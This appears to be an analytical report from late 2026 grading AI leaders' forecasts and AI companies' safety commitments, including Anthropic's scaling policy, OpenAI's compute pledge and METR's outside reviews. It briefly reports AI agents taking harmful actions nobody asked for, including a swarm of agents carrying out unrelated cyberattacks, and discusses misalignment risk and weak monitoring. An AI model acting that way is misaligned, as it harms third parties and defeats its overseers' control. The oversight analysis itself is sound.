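| Code merged at Anthropic | June 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

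For code in general, the forecast was badly wrong. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. That grade is only as reliable as the surveys Claude cited, but the gap between 25% and 90% is too wide for survey error to explain.

Amodei judged the forecast differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. He said this about seven months after the forecast, so even by his account the confirmation came slightly late. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* also applied the forecast to Anthropic, as the charitable reading, but concluded that it had not come true.

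Anthropic's later figures support Redwood. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had passed 90%. Amodei may have been counting code that engineers generated and then threw away, which would reconcile the two figures. But the forecast that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026 had failed at Anthropic too, although AI was writing essentially all the code for some individuals there. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, announced in January that he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

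A high AI share doesn't necessarily mean that people write less code. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If people wrote all of the earlier code and 20% of the new code, the amount they write has changed as follows:

human-written code now / human-written code before = 8 × 20% = 1.6

That would be a 60% increase. The increase would be smaller if AI's share were above 80%, and larger if the earlier total included any AI-written code. A reader would need to know the total amount of code, as well as AI's share of it, to judge what Amodei's forecast means for programmers' jobs.

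### Late, or wrong?

Amodei's forecast was wrong mostly because the event came later than he predicted, at least for Anthropic's own code. He has described his record similarly, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size hardly matters in a forecast for 2035 but is far too large for one with a six-month deadline.

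Apple's new Siri is a simpler case because users could see whether they had it. At its developer conference on June 10, 2024, Apple demonstrated a Siri that would draw on a user's messages and other personal information, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. Apple promised its first AI features for that fall and the rest over the next year. Apple advertised the personalized Siri on television before the features were ready. In March 2025 it admitted that the work was taking longer than expected and moved the release to "the coming year". The features were still missing at the end of 2025, so they were at least six months late.

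Elon Musk has been giving dates for Tesla's robotaxis for years. In April 2019 he told investors that more than a million would be on the road the next year, but there were none in 2020. On an earnings call in January 2022 he said he would be shocked if Tesla's cars did not drive themselves more safely than humans that year, but they still needed an attentive driver at the end of 2022.

On the January 2025 call, Musk promised paid, unsupervised rides in Austin, Texas, that June. Tesla started a service there on June 22, but with only a few cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat. A month later he told analysts that autonomous rides would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. At that point, Tesla was offering rides only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a person behind the wheel in the Bay Area. In January 2026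 it began giving some rides in Austin with no employee on board.

| Promise | Deadline | Result at the deadline | Who can grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's definition | Mainly OpenAI |
| AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | Depends on whose code counts |
| Apple's personalized Siri | About June 2025 | Missed, as Apple had admitted in March | Any iPhone owner |
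| A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Missed, with none in service | Anyone |
| Unsupervised Tesla rides in Austin | June 2025 | Partly met, with an employee on board | Any passenger |
| Tesla rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed, with two areas served | Anyone |

Companies fully met only one of the promises in the table, and it is the hardest one for outsiders to check. The table covers only a handful of famous cases, which can't establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to give more weight to promises whose results the public can see.

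Leaders miss their deadlines by different factors, so a forecaster can't correct for lateness by extending every deadline in the same proportion. OpenAI finished on time. Amodei's six-month deadline had stretched to at least 15 months by June 2026, or two and a half times as long, even counting only Anthropic's code. In 2019, Musk gave himself about 20 months, but Tesla's first paid rides took 74, almost four times as long, and used a tiny fraction of the million cars he had promised.

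A naive forecast of "not this year" for Tesla would have been right every year from 2020 to 2024, while Musk's dates were wrong. It would have failed in 2025 if rides with an employee on board count. A rule like this can have an excellent record and still miss the change that people most want to predict.

### Estimating a success rate

Famous promises are a biased sample, so a better estimate needs a list made before the results were known. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* comes close, since Taylor collects AI predictions every year and grades those whose dates have passed. Of 12 predictions about 2025, Taylor graded one correct, one partly correct and the other ten false, mostly false or likely false. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who had predicted that AI would fail most of a set of difficult tasks.

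Three of the 12 forecasts came from people speaking as company leaders, and all three failed. One was Amodei's forecast about code. In the other two, Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his software company, HOC, would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of that year.

One success in 12 is 8%. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the plausible range would be about 1% to 35%, and for the three leaders alone, a true success rate as high as 60% would be compatible with no successes. But Taylor calls the list a convenience sample, prefers specific near-term claims, and notes that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect more from AI. Half of the 12 also date from 2025 itself, and Taylor published them together with their grades, so the outcomes may have affected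 the selection.

Taylor's list of predictions for 2026 doesn't have that last problem, because Taylor compiled it before anyone knew the results. The table covers the predictions made by current or former heads and founders of technology companies, plus one by OpenAI. With less than a month of the year left, most can be graded using METR's and OpenAI's figures.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Grade in early December 2026 |
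|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026 | Heading for a miss |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | AI probably better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen | Heading for a miss |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI that can act over unlimited periods | Heading for a miss |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Right, perhaps a few months late |
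| OpenAI | AI capable of very small discoveries | Right, and too cautious |
| Bindu Reddy, Abacus.AI | No AGI that automates work for at least 18 months | Right so far |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI writing most of the code for Meta's coding agents within 12 to 18 months | Needs Meta's own figures |
| Victor Taelin, HOC | AGI in 2026, more likely than not | Depends on the definition |

Three of the six gradable predictions are right, or two of five without Reddy's, which predicted that something would not happen. That is much better than the record for 2025. The wrong predictions are also easy to recognize in advance, because they all contain words like "any" or "infinitely". A claim about every job is false if there is a single exception, and OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of the model-serving code that its researchers ask them to write.

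Companies can also underestimate progress, as OpenAI did in its own prediction. On October 6, 2026, it released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model, far more than the "very small discoveries" it had expected that year. These results are also the main evidence for Schmidt's forecast. A forecaster who had learned from 2025 to discount everything technology leaders say would have been wrong about mathematics.

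Taelin's prediction shows how a missed date can lead to a dispute about what a term means. For the 2025 bet, he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. OpenAI's October release included computer-checked versions of many proofs, so AI has arguably now met that definition, though few people would call it AGI on that basis.

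### Why leaders give dates

An ambitious date can help a company raise money. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Altman announced the research intern goal on the day OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation. The new structure gave OpenAI new ways to raise capital, according to *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* (Shah, 2025). Altman therefore had a reason to mention an impressive goal that day whether or not he thought it likely, though the timing doesn't show that he exaggerated.

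Announcing a date also helps with recruiting, since researchers want to work where the next breakthrough will happen. It can deter rivals too. A startup may not try to build something that OpenAI expects to finish within a year, and its investors may be even less willing to fund the attempt. But the same announcement can push a large competitor to spend more, so deterrence is a weaker incentive than the first two.

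Going public, by contrast, gives leaders a reason to be more cautious, because careless statements carry more legal risk around a share sale. Forecasts about jobs may be an example. In 2025 Altman warned that entry-level work was at serious risk, and Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, wrote that both had softened their tone by May 2026, while their companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about the economic effects. Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and produce far more.

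The planned share sales may have influenced them, but so may the evidence. Rogelberg cites Yale Budget Lab research that found no significant change since ChatGPT's release in the mix of occupations or in how long people in the most exposed jobs stay unemployed. But tech companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May 2026, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025. Overall, Altman was right to say that less had happened than he expected, and forecasters should give the employment data more weight than his change of tone. Amodei's original forecast runs to 2030, so it has not yet failed.

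Company leaders aren't cautious about every subject before a share sale. Days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its offering, it published the 80% figure for code and a warning that AI might soon build its own successors. Some observers suspected that it was trying to stir up interest in the shares, according to Nolan. Anthropic later said much the same in its prospectus, where false statements are most dangerous, which suggests that it believed what it wrote. Leaders preparing to sell shares have less reason to play down rapid progress, which attracts buyers, than mass unemployment, which brings a company political trouble.

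### What leaders know that outsiders don't

There is a good case for taking leaders seriously despite these incentives, because they see models months before the public does and decide which projects get researchers and computing power. Altman called the intern and the later AI researcher the "core thrust of our research program", so his forecast was partly a statement about OpenAI's budget, like guidance on capital spending.

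The intern forecast also seems to have been informative. METR's measure stood at about an hour in March 2025. In one outside forecast on Taylor's list, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumed that it would double roughly every 170 days, which gives about nine hours by September 2026. METR's latest figure of 27 hours and its current doubling time of 3.6 months imply around 17 hours for that month. OpenAI's "few days" is 24 hours if it means three workdays. The 17-hour estimate is about midway between the trend and the promise. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks since 2025, but someone who raised their forecast above the trend after hearing Altman would have moved it in the right direction.

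But Apple also controlled its own budget and could test the new Siri before promising it, and Musk had more data on Tesla's cars than any outsider. Inside knowledge probably helps most when the company will use the product itself. OpenAI's intern could fail often and still be useful, because a researcher could correct it. Siri has to work for millions of people who won't check its answers, and a robotaxi that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand trips is unusable. Leaders who see an impressive demonstration may underestimate how long it takes to remove the remaining errors.

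OpenAI's next deadline, March 2028, is for what it now calls an "automated AI researcher". Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In August 2026 high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced, so a large rise in that share would be an early sign of progress. Forecasters have time to agree on a test before OpenAI announces a result, such as whether an outside evaluator will find by March 31, 2028 that OpenAI's agents can complete at least half of a set of month-long research projects without help.

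## Safety commitments and what companies then did

Safety commitments depend less on luck in research than product promises do, which often fail because the technology isn't ready. A company can nearly always run a test, publish a document or let in an auditor if it accepts the drawbacks, so its record of kept and broken commitments mostly shows how willing it was to follow through. Forecasters also want to know whether a company's earlier documents contain signs that it is about to make or drop a commitment.

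### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

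The researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. To earn the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

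| Commitment | Average of 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
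| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 13% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The average score for securing weights has two values because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in their text and 100% in their detailed table. The top score, for marking AI-made content, is inflated because half the companies make no audio or image models and got those points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

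A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason to keep security arrangements secret. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any relevant step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with Thorn, a child-safety organization, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

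The study is also weak evidence that the promises changed anything. It doesn't compare the companies that signed with those that didn't, or with their own behavior before signing. In one query, the researchers searched for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so some of the points may be for work that came before the promise. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it needed to do anyway to sell them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the second group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better.

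The scores can still help a forecaster decide what to look at, because they suggest that the content of a commitment matters more than which company made it. Forecasting a 53% chance for every combination of company and indicator gives a Brier score of 0.249. Using each company's average instead would lower it to about 0.211, and using each indicator's average would lower it to about 0.155. Nobody knew these averages in advance, so these results aren't a forecasting record.

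### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain which dangers would make them hold back a model and how they would test for those dangers. Four more companies joined later. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025.

Eight of the 20 signatories had published no safety framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), while 12 (60%) had. That rate slightly overstates how many followed through, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates the first of these, Anthropic's, to September 2023. Of the other 17 companies, nine (53%) published a framework.

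That is stronger evidence that commitments predict behavior than anything in the White House study. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with frameworks, so hardly any company outside the group had published one. A forecaster who expected only signatories to publish would have been mostly right. The signatories may have been planning to publish anyway, which would weaken the case that the pledge caused them to publish but would not make it less useful for forecasting.

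The deadline seems to have mattered too. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted 12 by May of that year, and the total was still about 12 in December. Few if any of the companies that missed the deadline published a framework in the following months, so forecasters should have treated a missed deadline as a sign of abandonment more than of delay.

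*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It concluded that the wording is often too vague for readers to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterward whether it kept its commitments. However, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

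### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI's best-known safety pledge was precise, unlike those frameworks. In July 2023, the company announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the 20% of compute it had been promised. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this, but Leike's complaint makes the report credible.

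The pledge gave a percentage but was still ambiguous. It didn't specify how much of the compute the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have said in 2024 that most of it was still to come. It also covered only compute secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's supply was growing very fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and secured another 900 over the next four years. The pledge would cover 20 units, or 2% of the total, while many readers probably expected it to cover 20% of the total.

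In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That may be more compute, but the target is much easier to meet because safety efforts could include testing and filtering ordinary products. The original four-year period ends in July 2027. A forecaster would need to choose between the two versions before then, and would still depend on OpenAI for the compute figures.

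### OpenAI's mission statement

A company may change how it describes itself before it changes its policies. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must describe its mission every year in a public tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording in the 2016 to 2024 returns, showing each edit. Willison notes that the statement has legal weight because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

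OpenAI dropped a passage about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing plans from the mission statement in its tax return for 2018, according to a summary of Willison's work on paper-clips-net.pages.dev (2026). By 2021 the aim had changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, the mission is only to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

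Fortune (2026) reported this as the removal of all safety language, and wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier return. The early returns used the phrase "safe AI" instead, but all of them mentioned safety in some form. OpenAI had used almost the same words as the new sentence in its public charter since 2018, and in those years it also published safety frameworks and made the 20% pledge. A forecaster can therefore learn little about safety policy from the new sentence. The removal of the phrase about financial return fits OpenAI's change of structure more closely.

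Tax returns arrive too late to be leading indicators. OpenAI's return for 2024 came out in November 2025, just after OpenAI completed its restructuring. If the 2018 return took as long, it appeared around November 2019, about nine months after OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model, which showed that it was becoming less open.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has publicly revised its safety framework several times, which makes it a better test of early warnings. When the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

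In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. Within a week, SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of nonbinding goals. The table compares these and later changes with earlier public statements.

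| Earlier statement | Later change | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: the policy allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without similar ones | February 2026: Anthropic drops the commitment to pause | 16 months |
| October 2025: Anthropic publishes a trial risk report, with a review by METR | February 2026: the policy adds regular risk reports and some outside review | 4 months |
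| June 2026: Anthropic suggests a slowdown if rivals join in | September 2026: Amodei proposes a plan for one | 3 months |
| August 31, 2026: Anthropic plans a METR review of security incidents | September 2026: Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators | About two weeks |

The trial risk report is the clearest early signal of a later commitment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as "practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations". From that description, a reader could have predicted that such reports would become part of the policy. Companies often try out a procedure before promising it, because a promise is safer to make once staff know they can keep it.

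The clause about rivals was a subtler warning, and it shows why exceptions to a commitment deserve as much attention as the commitment itself. It showed what reason Anthropic would give for dropping the pause, though not that the company intended to drop it. In 2026 Anthropic's explanation was that its competitors were not holding back, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

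These four examples can't show how often such signals predict a change, because each starts from a change already known to have happened. A fair test would also include the trials, exceptions and proposals in Anthropic's documents that weren't followed by a change.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further revisions to the policy since February, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A forecast about whether Anthropic will cross a threshold therefore has to specify the version of the policy.

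### Slowing down, alone or with rivals

In June 2026, four months before filing its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the idea also depended on some means of enforcement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned this into a three-step plan and marked which step Anthropic would take by itself.

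| Step | Who has to act | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have | Anthropic alone | Started in October |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Rival companies in democracies, with government support | Amodei had proposed legislation |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The US and other governments | The US and China had taken steps toward an incident hotline |

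Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making the same division. Anthropic tells investors that it will admit embedded evaluators, but that slowing development has to happen across the industry. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On the cover page, Anthropic says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people and the long-term benefit of humanity. This legally allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit, but doesn't require them to slow down in any particular situation.

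A forecaster should take the conditional wording literally. Anthropic repeated the condition in a document where false statements have especially serious consequences. A month later, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still arguing for a slower pace. Unless rivals or governments act, the best forecast is that Anthropic will not make a large, lasting cut in its pace of development.

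Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents where AI agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. In the worst incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. Amodei gives two reasons for the plan: that incident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In this case, the incidents were a better early sign that companies would slow down than any pledge was.

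### Letting an outsider check

Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators is easier to grade than its other recent commitments. Amodei made the promise in September 2026, and on October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get access. The company's planned review of its security incidents, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), had already suggested METR as the likely partner.

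METR's reviews show what an outsider can add to a company's safety claims. In October 2025 Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 it had raised its estimate to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as a best guess, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

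They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This affects how long forecasters can expect the rating to last. If risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it should rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

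In November METR reached a similar conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even a well-informed outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a commitment tied to a threshold has taken effect.

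Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review, which relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The embedded evaluators have stronger rights. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that these six METR staff can publish their findings without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

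Anthropic soon used that right. It justified its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study described earlier, by saying that the evidence could help other developers. The October review was published without redactions, probably in part because its authors had seen less confidential information. Better access can therefore make an evaluator's judgment more reliable but harder for others to check.

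Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't serve as a check on Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it has. The last point is correct and important, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But METR can be useful to forecasters without authority if it publishes judgments that Anthropic would rather not make itself, and it has done so.

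### What makes a commitment predictive

A commitment might be a better guide to a company's conduct if it includes a number, a date, a named owner, an outside check or a penalty. The table has no column for penalties because none of the five commitments below carried a specific penalty when companies made it.

| Commitment | Number | Date | Named owner | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
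| White House commitments | No | No | No | None built in | 53% of indicators met, on public evidence |
| Seoul frameworks | No | February 2025 | No | Anyone can look for the document | 12 of 20 companies published |
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | Yes | July 2027 | Two team leaders | No | Reportedly far short when the team closed |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Some, until 2024 | No | A responsible scaling officer | Limited | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
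| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | "Now" | Amodei | METR is the evaluator | Started in about a month |

The most precise pledge has one of the worst records, so including a number clearly isn't enough to make a company keep its pledge. The commitments with the best records have results that outsiders can see, such as a published document or evaluators on site. But they also required companies to give up little. Hosting six evaluators costs a company like Anthropic almost nothing, while a fifth of OpenAI's compute was worth a great deal and a pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. How much a company had to give up explains the pattern at least as well as visibility does, and five cases, two of them from one company, are too few to separate the two explanations.

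It may soon be possible to test whether penalties make companies keep their safety commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so bad publicity from a ruling would probably hurt it more than the fine.

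Some of the reasons companies give for revising a pledge are good. A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's argument about competitors is also reasonable up to a point, since a pause by one company would do less good if the others carried on. But competitors were just as foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment that lasts only until they become a problem is little help in predicting what a company will do when people most want to rely on it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests another motive, noting that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it weakened its policy. That is weak evidence, because the valuation was rising so fast that almost any decision would fit the pattern.

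Whether a documented revision counts as a broken promise depends on why commitments are being graded. Anthropic changed its policy openly and apparently before it had met the conditions for a pause, so it is unfair to say it secretly broke its rules. But someone who used the 2023 text to predict what Anthropic would do in 2026 would have been wrong. For forecasting, commitments should be graded against their original wording, with "withdrawn before it was tested" as a separate grade from "kept" and "broken".

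OpenAI and Anthropic made three of the five commitments individually, and so far only one of those three, the promise about evaluators, has clearly been kept. Because the sample is so small, the success rate depends heavily on how the withdrawn pause is counted. The rate is one in three if the pause counts as a failure and one in two if it is excluded.

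## Corporate sources against trend lines, expert panels and prediction markets

Besides corporate promises and budgets, anyone forecasting AI progress can use trends in test results, expert panels, prediction markets, and satellite images of data centers. A corporate statement is worth reading only if it improves on these other sources, which differ a lot in what they predict and how early.

### Extending METR's trend line

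The best-known trend line for AI capabilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It is a measure of task difficulty rather than of how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

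When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues. Extending the trend from the current 27 hours takes one line:

horizon after t months = 27 hours × 2^(t / doubling time in months)

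The table compares three doubling times. The middle one, 135 days, is the estimate for the first part of 2025 from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). A month of work is about 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon in November 2028 | Month-long tasks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,740 hours | September 2027 |
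| 4.4 months | 180 hours | 1,150 hours | November 2027 |
| 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours | June 2028 |

Extrapolated two years ahead, the fastest trend gives a time horizon longer than a working year, and the slowest gives less than two months. Varying the 3.6-month doubling time by just 10% in either direction gives one-year forecasts from 220 to 350 hours.

The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would shift the date for month-long tasks by about four months, less than the nine months between the table's first and last rows.

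A deeper problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this is mainly a reason not to fit one trend line to the whole history.

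The trend has a good record for 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to that forecast. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Julian Schrittwieser forecast that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. This also looks right on METR's measure, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

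That same result led Cotra to abandon the January forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed in March that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence for such a large change, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since switched to harder tasks, which makes both comparisons inexact, but the January forecast looks much better than the revision.

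It is less clear how well the time horizon predicts useful work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

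Company data can correct the trend line. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Naam found that benchmark trends put the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from staff giving agents tasks that nobody could complete as written, which would keep success below 80% however able the model was. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also argues, from METR's own data, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

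### How far compute predicts capability

Forecasters who follow capital spending assume that more compute produces more capable models, and the basic evidence for this is strong. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. But a given drop in error doesn't correspond to a known gain in ability, and forecasts of capabilities based on compute have been both too high and too low.

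In early 2025 developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that this and larger training runs could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By then, several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's and progress was faster than before, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

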